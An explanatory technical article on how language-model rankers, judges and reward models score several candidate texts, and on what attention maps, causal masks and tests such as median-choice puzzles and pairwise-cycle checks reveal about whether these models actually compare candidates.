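# Attention maps as evidence that a language model compares candidate texts before scoring them

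## What is an attention matrix, and how does a language model score several texts?

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, predict the next piece of a text. Many now also score texts. Search engines use them to reorder documents by relevance to a query. Developers use them as judges that pick the better of two answers, and as reward models, whose scores are used to train other models. Often one prompt contains several candidates, which are the texts to be scored, such as answers, summaries or documents. Builders tend to say that the model compares the candidates before it scores them. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), for example, says that its reward model does "direct comparative reasoning" because it reads all the answers in a single sequence.

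Part of the evidence for such claims comes from attention maps. Attention is a mechanism that controls how strongly each piece of the text draws on the pieces before it. It produces a grid of numbers called the attention matrix, which a researcher with access to the model's internals can colour in to make an attention map. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. The paper was about machine translation, but it also mentioned more interpretable models as a possible "side benefit" of attention.

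A judge model might receive an instruction, a news article, summary A, summary B and the closing line "Better summary:", and answer with A or B. If the instruction takes up 50 tokens (the words or word fragments a model reads), the article 600, each summary 80 and the closing line 3, the input is 813 tokens long. The model produces its verdict at the final colon, which is called the score position.

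### Layers, heads and the residual stream

The model turns each of the 813 tokens into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which processes each token's vector separately with the same weights at every position. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix to make it longer, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original length.

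Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. All later layers read from it and add to it. When the vector at the last word of summary A reaches layer 20, it is the word's initial vector plus the outputs of the first nineteen layers, which may include a good deal of information about the article, but the axis of an attention map still labels that position with only the word.

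An attention sublayer consists of several heads that run side by side, each with its own learned weights, and each head produces its own attention matrix for every prompt. *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (Tian, Mo and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model. *Re³Rank* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3 models for ranking, which have 448 heads at the smallest size (28 layers of 16) and 1,152 at the two larger ones (36 layers of 32). These models therefore produce hundreds of attention matrices, or more than a thousand, for each prompt, and any single picture shows a selection from them or an average over them.

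### The attention formula

Each head computes three vectors for every token by multiplying the token's residual stream with three learned matrices. The query encodes what kind of information is useful at the position that is doing the reading. The key describes a position for the purpose of matching. The value is the content that the head carries away from a position if the match is good. Stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices Q, K and V, and the head's computation is

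Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of each query and key. The product QKᵀ holds one number for every pair of tokens, the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, and a large dot product means a good match. The division by √d keeps these numbers in a workable range. As Vaswani and colleagues point out, if the components of the two vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and very large inputs push the softmax into a region where training barely moves it. The softmax then exponentiates each number and divides by the total of its row, so that every row becomes a set of positive shares adding up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

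These shares are the attention weights, which make up the attention matrix. The last step multiplies the matrix by V, giving each token a weighted average of the value vectors. Another learned matrix converts this average, and the head adds the result to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it carries. An attention map shows only where the head reads from and leaves out V, which is one source of error in interpreting the map.

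Models that write from left to right also need a causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Without it, a model in training could simply copy the next word instead of predicting it. The implementation is blunt. Before the softmax, the program sets every forbidden score to minus infinity, and the exponential of minus infinity is zero. For a three-word text and some made-up scores the matrix looks like this:

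| Reading token | The | mayor | resigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| mayor | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 |
| resigned | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Every entry above the diagonal is zero, so the matrix is lower triangular, and each row sums to one. The first token can attend only to itself, so its single weight is always one. Since each row has a fixed sum, a larger weight on summary B in the score position's row means less weight on something else. For the judge's 813 tokens, the triangle holds 330,891 weights per head, or roughly 339 million across the heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

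Because of the mask, anything meant to affect how the model reads a text has to come before that text in the prompt. Ranking methods that measure attention from a query to the documents put the documents first and the query last. *HeadRank* (2026) does this and gives the mask as the reason. Gupta, You and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable In-context Ranking with Generative Models*, put the query both in the opening instruction and at the end. Ranking got noticeably worse when they dropped the first copy. They guess that the early copy lets the model take the query into account as it processes each document.

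### Formats for scoring several texts

In pointwise scoring, the model processes each candidate in a separate run. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Podolak, Janićijević and colleagues, 2025) reprints the standard prompts for document ranking. The pointwise prompt contains the query, a single passage, and a yes-or-no question about whether the passage answers the query. The ranking program sorts the passages by the logits of "yes" and "no", the raw scores that the model gives to possible next tokens, so it doesn't need the written answer. Another method is to prompt the model for a question that the passage would answer and use the probability of the actual query as the score. Conventional reward models are also pointwise, but they compute the score with a scalar head, a small added network that converts the final vector at the last token into one number. In all these methods, the model never processes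 two candidates together, and the only comparison happens outside the model, when the candidates are sorted by score.

Joint scoring puts two or more candidates into the same prompt. The pairwise version shows two and asks for the better one, like the judge of the two summaries. The model answers with a label, and the probabilities of the two labels give a finer score than the label alone. In an example from *Leveraging Reference Documents for Zero-Shot Ranking via Large Language Models* (2025), passage A gets 0.7 and passage B gets 0.3. The order of the two candidates can affect the answer, so some systems run both orders. The judge in *MatrixReward* (2026) returns A, B or TIE, and a tie counts as half a win for each answer. When the program runs both orders, it averages the outcomes. Pairwise scoring can take a lot of computation, since a hundred documents make 4,950 pairs, although a sorting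 algorithm can skip most of them.

Setwise prompts were designed to reduce that computation. The model sees a handful of labelled passages and outputs the label of the most relevant one, and a sorting algorithm uses many such choices to build the full ranking. In *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025), however, a setwise prompt yields a subset of relevant documents rather than a single winner. The labels can again supply a score for every option. In *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), the prompt ends in "Best answer:", the program adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens that spell each option, and a softmax over the options turns the sums into shares.

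Listwise prompts ask for the whole ranking, such as 2 > 3 > 1. *InsertRank* (Seetharaman, Dhole and Bansal, 2025) distinguishes pointwise from listwise scoring by the input: pointwise scoring is (query, document) → score, and listwise scoring is (query, all documents) → ranking. Long lists may not fit into one prompt. *RankLLM* (Sharifymoghaddam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution, a window that starts at the bottom of the list, reorders the documents it covers and slides upward with some overlap. It also describes models that order all the documents by the logits of the first output token instead of writing out a ranking. *EvoRS* (2026) lists dependence on which texts are in the set, and on their order, among the main risks of listwise scoring.

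A scalar head can also score answers jointly. Yang and colleagues concatenate the question and all the answers, with a separator token between them, and pass the vector at each answer's last token through a two-layer network that outputs that answer's score. The causal mask lets each position draw only on itself and earlier text, so the last answer's score can draw on all the other answers, but the first answer's score can draw on none of them and is in effect pointwise. Yang and colleagues shuffle the answers during training, which keeps the model from learning to favour a position, but whichever answer comes first is still scored without information from the others.

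The third place to read a score is the attention matrix itself. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, place the documents before the query and add up, over all heads and layers, the weights that the query's tokens give to each document token. They do the same with "N/A" in place of the query, subtract the result to remove attention unrelated to the query, discard tokens with abnormally negative values, and sum over each document. The model generates no text. Yan and colleagues instead have a first model write out its reasoning about the documents, then score each document by the attention that the reasoning tokens give it in only two selected heads. In systems like these, a map of the heads used for scoring shows the numbers that make up the score, so it is not evidence about the score. For the judge with two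 summaries, as for most judges and reward models, the verdict comes from a label or a scalar head, and the link between map and score is an open question.

### How to draw a map

Early tools drew attention token by token. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) presents one that connects words with lines of varying strength, one head at a time, and can filter out all but the lines from sentence A to sentence B. With 813 tokens, the lines blur together, so researchers who study ranking sum the attention over blocks of tokens and show the totals in a small grid.

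An analyst first needs the attention weights, which are available only for models whose internals are open. Even then, the software may not store them. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used library, lists several interchangeable routines for computing attention. Fast ones such as FlashAttention-2 compute the matrix in small tiles and never store the whole, so the analyst has to switch to the plain, slower routine.

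Then comes the choice of heads and layers, and it is the one with the most room for accident. Gupta and colleagues averaged over all heads and over layers 16 to 21 of a model that they had fine-tuned for ranking. Others pick individual heads. How much hangs on the choice is visible in ranking, where a bad selection costs accuracy. Tian and colleagues ranked documents by attention in one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with different selections of heads, and measured accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100:

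| Heads used | General search tasks (BEIR) | Reasoning-heavy search tasks (BRIGHT) |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 37.7 | 11.1 |
| Heads with the most attention to the relevant document | 42.5 | 12.6 |
| Heads that also give little attention to irrelevant documents | 36.9 | 16.7 |

The bottom selection is the worst of the three on one benchmark and the best on the other. An attention map depends on the selection in the same way, but it has no accuracy figure to reveal a poor choice. The evidence can also be circular, because heads that an analyst picked for their attention to the right answer will show attention to the right answer.

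The third step sums tokens into blocks. For a reading block X and an attended block Y, the usual quantity is

M(X → Y) = (1/|X|) Σₜ Σⱼ Aₜⱼ, with t running over the tokens of X and j over those of Y

The cell for X and Y is the total attention each token of X gives to Y, averaged over the tokens of X. If the blocks cover the entire prompt, each row of the small grid still sums to one. The analyst has to decide where to put tokens that aren't part of any summary, such as the heading "Summary A:", the line breaks and the first token. In many models the first token is an attention sink, which takes a large share of attention whatever the text is about. Averaging also hides strong attention from a few tokens. If four of the 80 tokens in summary B give half their attention to summary A and the other 76 give none, the cell's value is 0.025.

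Attention maps also depend on normalisation. Suppose the score position gives 0.30 of its attention to the article and 0.10 to summary A. The article gets three times as much in total, but it has 600 tokens against the summary's 80, so the summary gets two and a half times as much per token (0.00125 against 0.0005). Both maps are correct, but the first suggests that the verdict draws more on the article, and the second that it draws more on the summary. Totals can favour long documents because many small weights add up. Chen and colleagues argue that their totals escape this bias because each query token's weights sum to 1, but a long document can still collect a larger share of that sum. Subtracting the "N/A" baseline is the better safeguard.

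Even a carefully computed map can mislead through its colour scale. A cell of 0.02 looks blank on a linear scale that runs up to 0.6 but stands out on a logarithmic one. Some papers scale each row separately, which makes the largest cell in every row equally dark. The axes also differ between papers. Gupta and colleagues put the attended blocks on the rows, so the dark first row in their figure shows attention *to* the instruction. In most formulas, including the ones above, that would be the first column. A map may show one prompt or an average over thousands.

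### The map of the two-summary judge

The rows of the judge's map are the reading blocks, and the columns are the attended blocks. The map has five rows, and the bottom one covers only the score position, which is the colon at the end.

| Reading block | Instruction | Article | Summary A | Summary B | Closing line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | within itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Article | article to task | within the article | 0 | 0 | 0 |
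| Summary A | A to task | A to its source | within A | 0 | 0 |
| Summary B | B to task | B to its source | B to A | within B | 0 |
| Score position | verdict to task | verdict to source | verdict to A | verdict to B | verdict to closing line |

A fixed rule sets ten of the 25 cells to zero, even in an untrained model. The article comes before both summaries, so its row is the same whichever summaries follow. The two cells in the article column for rows A and B show how much each summary's tokens attend to the article. One would look for traces of fact-checking there, though ordinary overlap in wording could also fill these cells. The diagonal cells show how much the tokens in each block attend to their own block, and much of that attention only reflects grammar.

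Only the cell from B to A holds cross-candidate attention, meaning attention from one candidate's tokens to another's. The cell from A to B is zero. The bottom row differs because a single token there attends to both summaries, each of which may already have a finished assessment in its own residual stream. Information about the two summaries can therefore be combined in two places, the tokens of summary B or the closing line. If the judge runs again with the summaries swapped, the closing line can still attend to both, but the cross-candidate cell now holds attention from the former A to the former B.

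## What would show that a model compares candidates, and do scoring models do it?

The word "compare" covers several different computations. In pointwise scoring, the model scores each candidate separately, and only the program that sorts the scores compares them.

A model given two summaries of a news article in one prompt might still rate summary A from the article and A alone, rate B the same way, and then, at the score position, pick the label of the higher-rated summary. This is separable scoring. The model compares only the two finished ratings, so two separate runs could have produced the same verdict. In relational comparison, the content of one candidate changes how the model evaluates another. For example, summary A may look complete until summary B mentions a court ruling that A left out.

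When model builders, including Yang and colleagues, say their models compare candidates, they usually mean relational comparison. That claim is testable only if there is some result that separable scoring could never produce.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, write the distinction as two formulas. With x for the context, q for the question, cᵢ for one candidate and C for the whole set, the score sᵢ is either

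independent: sᵢ = f(x, q, cᵢ)

or interacting: sᵢ = g(x, q, cᵢ, C)

An independent score stays the same whatever else is in the set. An interacting score can depend on the other candidates but doesn't have to. A model given C in a joint prompt can still score each candidate independently, so the prompt format alone doesn't show whether the model compares them.

### Why a softmax is not a comparison

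Many systems end with a softmax over the candidates' scores, which makes each candidate's probability depend on the other candidates' scores. This can look like comparison. In the earlier example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 became probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a candidate that scores 3 replaces the third one, the probabilities become 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The first candidate's probability drops from 0.67 to 0.24, although the model evaluated it as before.

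The odds between the first two candidates are about 2.7 in both sets. For any candidates a and b, the shared total cancels, leaving pₐ/p_b = exp(sₐ − s_b), so a softmax can never reverse the order of two candidates whose scores stay the same. Li and colleagues therefore ask whether the other candidates can affect sᵢ itself, and ignore how the system normalises the scores afterwards.

A training loss can mislead in the same way. Conventional reward models learn from pairs of answers through the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss compares two answers during training, but the trained model scores each answer on its own.

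### The median test

If a model scores each candidate independently, changing one candidate can't reverse the order of two others, so a test for comparison can require such a reversal. Li and colleagues do this by making the median the right choice. In the set {2, 5, 8}, the right choice is 5. Replacing 8 with 1 gives {1, 2, 5}, so the right choice becomes 2, even though neither 2 nor 5 has changed.

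An independent scorer would need s(5) > s(2) for the first set and s(2) > s(5) for the second, but both scores are the same in each set. It can therefore get one set right but not both, whatever its size or training. The same argument applies to separable scoring inside one prompt, where the merits of 2 and 5 are also fixed and the candidate with the larger merit ranks higher.

A model that reliably gets both halves of such pairs right is therefore comparing the candidates in some way, but the test doesn't show where the comparison happens. The model could extract the number from each candidate separately and find the middle one only at the score position, which can attend to all of them. It would then pass without any cross-candidate attention.

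### What a small model learns to compare

Li and colleagues built two families of test pairs. In the first, the model has to choose the software tool with the median fee. In the second, all but one of the tools can be matched with another that does the same job but is described in different words, and the model has to find the odd one out. For example, if two tools translate Japanese into English and one merges PDFs, the PDF tool is right. If a second PDF merger replaces one of the translators, the remaining translator is right. The sets hold three, five or seven candidates. A pair counts as solved only if the right candidate wins both times, by a margin that rules out ties.

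All the scorers start from Qwen3.5-2B-Base, an open model with about two billion parameters. The study has eight configurations, of which three matter most here. The pointwise scorer uses a small network to turn each candidate's final vector into a score. The setwise scorer uses the logits of the candidates' letters. Candidate Attention, a hybrid, encodes each candidate separately, then lets the resulting vectors attend to one another in one added layer before scoring them.

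The ordinary training data consist of 115,366 examples of classification, question answering and similar tasks. In two other mixtures, relational puzzles replace 10% or 50% of the examples, while the number of training steps stays the same. The table gives the percentage of pairs solved, first for new pairs of the kind used in training, then for pairs with unfamiliar number ranges, tool functions and wording.

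| Training data | Setwise | Pointwise | Candidate Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 7.7 / 5.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Ordinary only | 3.3 / 6.7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 10% relational | 99.3 / 83.3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 50% relational | 99.3 / 81.0 | 0 / 0 | 8.6 / 0 |

The pointwise zeros follow from the arithmetic, so the setwise column is more informative. Random guessing solves about 6% of pairs if the three set sizes are equally common, so a model with every candidate in its prompt was still at chance after more than 100,000 ordinary examples. When relational puzzles made up a tenth of the training data, the same design solved nearly all the familiar pairs and most of the unfamiliar ones. The design was therefore capable of comparing candidates, but ordinary training did little to encourage comparison.

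Candidate Attention also has access to the whole set, but it mostly failed. The 8.6% is an average over three training runs with widely different results. With a lower learning rate for the added layer, one run reached 79.3% on familiar pairs but only 3.3% on unfamiliar ones, so it had not learned the median as a general rule. Li and colleagues conclude that "access to other candidates does not guarantee effective comparison".

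They also ran the scorers on 9,156 requests from five existing benchmarks, which involve choosing things such as tools, functions and web page elements. After ordinary training, the setwise scorer did better than the pointwise one on the tool benchmark MetaTool (85.2% against 77.6%) and the function-calling benchmark BFCL (83.6% against 71.3%). It did worse on Open-Jev, a mixed set of decisions (60.9% against 64.2%).

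The leads may not come from comparison. Most of the BFCL gap comes from yes-or-no questions about whether the available functions can handle a request. The right answer is yes in only 16.5% of cases, but the pointwise scorer said yes 52.3% of the time and the setwise scorer 26.1%, so the gap is largely due to their different thresholds for saying yes. One Open-Jev game favours pointwise scorers because the same seven moves are available at every step and one of them is nearly always right. Pointwise scorers picked that move 89.5% of the time, and the setwise scorer never did, apparently because it preferred certain letters rather than certain moves.

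The experiment tested one small model on two kinds of puzzle, and a much larger model might well find a median without special training. Still, the benchmarks show that a joint prompt can gain or lose many points for reasons unrelated to comparison.

One such reason is that a joint prompt often lets the model use the request when it processes each candidate. *Seeing the Options* (Li, 2026, a different Li) measured this effect for candidates that are cropped images of web page elements. Encoding each crop without the user's instruction lowered accuracy by 12 to 17 points compared with a joint prompt. Letting each crop attend to the instruction, but not to the other crops, recovered 11 to 13 of those points. Li also retrained the joint model with the crops isolated from one another, and its ranking accuracy fell by only 0.3 to 1.1 points. This suggests that attention between crops added little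 accuracy in this task. The answer token could still attend to every crop, so the model may still have compared them at the score position.

### Cycles in pairwise verdicts

The median test can't be used on a judge that takes two texts at a time, because there is no third text to replace. Instead, three of its verdicts can be checked for a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If every answer had a fixed merit, this couldn't happen, because A would have to beat C.

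Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in the judgments of two older OpenAI models on the instructions from AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark. They ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 4.0% to 8.5% of the instructions, depending on which three chatbots had written the answers, and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21% to 23%.

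A fixed preference for the first slot can't explain these cycles. Suppose the judge's log-odds for A over B are m(A) − m(B) + b when A comes first and m(A) − m(B) − b when A comes second, where m is a text's fixed merit and b is a bonus for the first slot. The average of the two probabilities that the judge picks A is above one half exactly when m(A) > m(B), so the averaged preferences follow merit and can't form a cycle. Xu and colleagues nevertheless find that position bias contributes to the cycles, which suggests that the bias varies with the texts.

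Near-ties are another likely source of cycles, since small random differences between calls can tip a close verdict. GPT-4-Turbo's rate of cycles was highest when the three chatbots were of similar quality. Any cycles that remain after accounting for these sources would be evidence that one answer affects how the judge evaluates another. They would not be a sign of a good judge, though, because a cycle leaves no clear winner, and the weaker judge had far more cycles.

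### What the causal mask lets each score depend on

Under the causal mask, the first score from Yang and colleagues' reward model can't depend on any other answer, and later scores can't depend on the answers that follow them. In the median example, the candidates could be 2, 5 and then either 8 or 1. The model scores 2 and 5 before it reaches the third number, so those scores are the same in both lists. But the median is 5 in the first list and 2 in the second, so the model must fail on one of the lists, just as an independent scorer would.

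In this design, a later candidate can never reverse the ranking of two earlier ones. If the number that changes comes first, the scores of 2 and 5 can both change with it. So whether relational comparison is possible depends on how the program happens to order the list.

Joint scoring was more accurate than separate scoring in tests by Yang and colleagues, but the two versions also used different losses, which may explain some of the gap. Averaged over six benchmarks of answers about images and videos, joint scoring reached 64.8% and separate scoring 54.0% when built on the model Molmo2-4B, and 65.1% and 63.0% when built on Qwen3-VL-4B. The joint version used cross-entropy, which applies a softmax to the scores of all the answers and rewards giving the best one a high share. The separate version used the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs. The losses are equivalent for two answers but differ for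 more, and about 35% of the examples in the full training set have more than two.

The detailed results for Qwen3-VL-4B are consistent with either explanation. Separate scoring did better on three of the four benchmarks that present answers in pairs, while joint scoring did better by 7 and 9 points on the two that present four answers at once. Joint scoring may have done better there because the model made good use of the additional answers, or because the cross-entropy loss trained it better to pick one answer out of four. A cleaner experiment would also apply the cross-entropy loss to scores from separate runs, which is possible because a softmax needs only the scores. The shared sequence would then be the only difference between joint and separate scoring.

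In *jina-reranker-v3*, Wang, Li and Xiao (2025) make a similar claim about a search model of the same name, which computes its scores differently. They write that each document can attend to the others and that the resulting vectors capture "comparative context". Their prompt states the query in the opening instruction, lists the documents with a marker token after each, and repeats the query at the end with its own marker. The program passes the vector at each marker through a small network. A document's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the final query vector, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction.

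Under the causal mask, the first document's vector cannot contain any information about the second. The first document therefore cannot attend to any other, and each later document can attend only to those before it, contrary to the statement that each document attends to the others. The query comes after all the documents, so its vector can depend on the entire list. If the list is 2, 5, 8 and the 8 is changed to 1, the vectors for 2 and 5 do not change, but the query vector can move from nearer the 5 to nearer the 2. This design could therefore pass the median test whatever order the documents are in.

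The Setwise Pointer, another of Li and colleagues' configurations, has almost the same readout and confirms that the route works. When half of its training data was relational, it solved 99.3% of the familiar pairs and 66.3% of the unfamiliar ones. With only a tenth, those figures fell to 45.0% and 36.7%, well below those of the scorer that reads letters at the end of the prompt.

Wang and colleagues trained jina-reranker-v3 for relevance, not on puzzles of this kind. One of their additional losses trains the model to rank the documents with a query vector from the opening instruction, which comes before all the documents and so can't reflect any of them. This favours document vectors that work without information about the list. Wang and colleagues attribute the model's lead over its predecessor (61.85 against 57.06 on a standard set of search tasks) to the new design, but the new model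 also has twice as many parameters.

Removing the causal mask would remove the asymmetry. *DiffuRank* (2026) ranks documents with a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens using the text on both sides. The prompt ends with one masked placeholder per document, and the program scores each document by the probabilities of "1" (relevant) and "0" (irrelevant) at its placeholder. Every document can attend to every other, but as with the setwise scorer, this doesn't prove that the model compares them.

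| Where the program reads the score | Can a later candidate change the first one's score? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each candidate's own last token | No | Yang and colleagues |
| Match between a candidate's vector and a query vector at the end | Yes, through the query vector | jina-reranker-v3 |
| Label logits at the score position | Yes, at the score position | The judge of two summaries |
| Placeholders at the end, with no causal mask | Yes, throughout the prompt | *DiffuRank* |

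### Order effects and pool effects

Much of the behavioural evidence concerns order. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed the relevant passage at each of the twenty positions in a list. Three existing ranking models did worse when it appeared late. A model they trained without varying the order of the lists averaged 50.2 out of 100 on ten search datasets when the passages were in the search engine's order, and 40.3 when they were shuffled. With training on lists that spread each passage over many positions, the average was 51.9 in both cases.

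Qiao and colleagues suggest two causes. Relevant passages tend to be near the top of training lists, and the architecture favours some positions, since early tokens often act as attention sinks and attention tends to fade with distance.

Pairwise judges have the same weakness. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across four families of open models, 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the two answers swapped places. Noise alone can't explain a rate that high. A judge that picks answer A with probability p, whatever the order, contradicts itself in 2p(1 − p) of cases, which is never more than half, so a higher rate requires a systematic bias towards one position. Stronger judges reverse their verdicts less often. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the reversal rate falls from 32.0% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to between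 11.7% and 14.7% for the much more accurate MiniMax models.

Order effects show that a model isn't scoring each candidate independently, because independent scores would be the same wherever the candidates appeared in the prompt. In this weak sense, the candidates interact. But a candidate's score may depend on its position without depending on the other text. A judge that always answers "A" picks a different summary whenever someone swaps the two, yet it uses the content of neither. A judge could also score each summary separately and add a small bonus to whichever comes first. Swapping the summaries would then reverse its choice whenever their scores before the bonus differed by less than the bonus. Even when the content of one candidate does affect how the model evaluates another, it may make the ranking worse.

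The absence of order effects is no better evidence of comparison. Wang and colleagues gave jina-reranker-v3 the same documents in descending, ascending and random order of initial relevance and obtained averages of 61.85, 61.45 and 62.24. This stability is useful to users, but a model that ignored all the other documents would have been just as stable.

A more telling experiment replaces one candidate with another of the same length and leaves the rest in their slots. If two unchanged candidates then swap order in the ranking, the change in the replaced candidate's content caused the swap. Judging whether the new order is an improvement requires a known right answer for both lists, which the median pairs supply.

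Scoring a whole pool together can also make scores more repeatable. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, used a judge model to reward another model's reasoning during training. In the pointwise version, the judge grades each answer from 0 to 1 in a separate call. In the groupwise version, it ranks all the answers with a correct final result in a single call. Each answer's reward is then the share of the others it beats, with ties counting half, minus the group's average. They repeated the judging four times on 500 questions with eight answers each. The average variance of an answer's reward was 0.026 in the pointwise version and 0.016 in the groupwise version.

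They credit the shared standard within a call, which is plausible but doesn't require the judge to compare answers. If the judge is stricter in one call than in the next, every answer in that call loses about the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. This would be equally true of a judge that scored each answer on its own merits. The two rewards also have different scales, and the groupwise reward is zero in every repeat for an answer with a wrong result, which lowers the variance if the average includes such answers. Repeatability also doesn't imply correctness, since a judge that always ranked the answers in the order listed would have no variance.

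The accuracy of the models trained with each reward is better evidence that the groupwise signal was useful. They averaged 55.9% on five benchmarks with the groupwise reward and 53.8% with the pointwise one. But besides using a shared prompt, the groupwise reward is relative to the group's average and leaves out wrong answers, and either of these features could account for some of the two-point difference.

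## What do attention maps show when a model ranks or judges texts?

The median test can show that a model compares candidates but not where in the model it does so, and attention maps seem a natural tool for finding the place. The most detailed maps of a ranking model come from Gupta and colleagues. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries and passages. Each training prompt listed 30 passages, each with its number at the start and end, as in "ID: 24". The model learned to write the number of the relevant passage.

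The first map shows attention between blocks of text, averaged over layers 16 to 21. The diagonal is strong because the tokens of a passage attend mostly to their own passage. They also attend a good deal to the opening instruction, which contains the query. They attend little to other passages, although some tokens attend to one or two. The second map shows the tokens at the end of the prompt in layer 18. A few of them, notably the final colon, attend mainly to the relevant passage, which is number 24 in this prompt. The third map follows the final tokens through all the layers. Their attention is weakly concentrated on the relevant passage at first. The concentration becomes strong between about layers 8 and 24, then persists or fades slightly.

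All three maps come from one randomly chosen prompt. Gupta and colleagues also measured the attention from the closing tokens to the passages across the whole validation set. They ranked the passages by the attention they received and counted how often the relevant one came first. Tokens near the end of the prompt and layers in the middle of the model gave the best results. With 50 passages per prompt, the attention ranking put the relevant passage first for 27.6% of queries, compared with 28.7% for the model's written answer and 24.8% for the search model that had supplied the passages.

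They report no such average for the lack of attention between passages, so that observation is based only on the single prompt. Averaging over heads and layers could also hide attention between passages. Mistral-7B has 32 heads per layer, so an average over six layers covers 192 heads. A single head with half its attention on other passages would add less than 0.003 to that average.

### Training a ranker without attention between passages

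Gupta and colleagues took the maps as a sign that a ranking model could do without most of the attention between passages, which makes long prompts require a lot of computation. So they trained a second version of the model, BlockRank, in which each passage's tokens can attend only to that passage and the instruction. The end of the prompt, which repeats the query, can still attend to everything.

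BlockRank differs from the ordinary model in two other ways. First, it changes the position encoding, which tells a model where each token stands in the text. BlockRank numbers the tokens of every passage from the same starting point, right after the instruction, as if each passage were the only one. The closing part starts at position 8,192. Second, BlockRank adds an attention loss in layer 20, which trains the model so that two tokens in the closing part, a colon and an opening bracket, give a larger share of their attention to the relevant passage than to the rest.

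The table gives the percentage of MS MARCO queries for which the relevant passage came first, again with 50 passages per prompt.

| Training | By written answer | By attention |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 28.7 | 27.6 |
| Full attention, with extra loss | 28.7 | 28.1 |
| BlockRank, without extra loss | 28.4 | 27.8 |
| BlockRank, with extra loss | 28.7 | 29.1 |
| BlockRank, trained on the extra loss alone | 15.8 | 28.6 |

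Without the extra loss, BlockRank's written answers were 0.3 points less accurate than the full-attention model's, a difference of about 21 of the 6,980 validation queries. With the extra loss, BlockRank matched the full-attention model. In BlockRank, a passage's vectors are the same whatever other passages are in the prompt, so anything that involves several passages has to happen in the closing part. These results show that a model can do this task without cross-candidate attention, which is plausible because whether a passage answers a query rarely depends on the other passages.

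The unrestricted model may still use cross-candidate attention. BlockRank learned the task under the restriction and may have found another way to reach the same accuracy. It also changes the position encoding so that passages share positions, which stops the model from favouring a passage for its place in the list. That change may have raised accuracy while the loss of cross-candidate attention lowered it. Gupta and colleagues don't report a version with only one of the two changes.

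When the list grew to 500 passages, BlockRank stayed at 28.7%, while the model with full attention fell to about 26.7%. Attention between passages may have interfered with ranking in such long lists. But the drop could also have come from the change in list length, because both models were trained on lists of 30. With 500 passages, the full-attention model has to use positions far beyond any in its training, while BlockRank keeps reusing the same ones.

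In the other result, which used prompts with 100 passages, removing the early copy of the query and leaving only the one at the end lowered the full-attention model's score by 1.5 points (from 28.7% to 27.2%) and BlockRank's by 4.9 points (from 29.1% to 24.2%). Attention between passages may have made up for part of the loss in the full-attention model. But the position encoding differs here too, and BlockRank's figures come from its attention ranking instead of its written answers.

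### Ranking by attention alone

Chen and colleagues had already used attention as a ranking score in 2024, with models they had not trained for ranking. Their method, in-context re-ranking, corrects the scores with an "N/A" query. They compared it on eleven search datasets with RankGPT, in which the same model writes out a ranking. They measured performance with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten.

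Mistral 7B averaged 46.6 across the datasets with attention and 40.1 with RankGPT. Much of that gap probably comes from formatting, because Mistral wrote a usable ranking only 34.3% of the time. Llama-3.1 8B did so 99.2% of the time, and its averages were much closer, at 49.1 with attention and 48.6 with RankGPT. Using attention also cut the time per query by more than 60%.

Llama's attention-based and written rankings have similar average scores, but their scores differ widely on some datasets. Attention scored much higher on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset (84.5 against 66.7), but lower on DBPedia-Entity, an entity-search dataset (35.3 against 41.4), and on TREC DL20, a set of web searches (51.9 against 63.9). Chen and colleagues attribute the DBPedia-Entity result to attention on documents that merely share words with the query. For the web searches, they suspect that Llama's training included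 similar ranking data, which could have skewed its attention. These differences show that the attention score does not simply reproduce the ranking the model would write.

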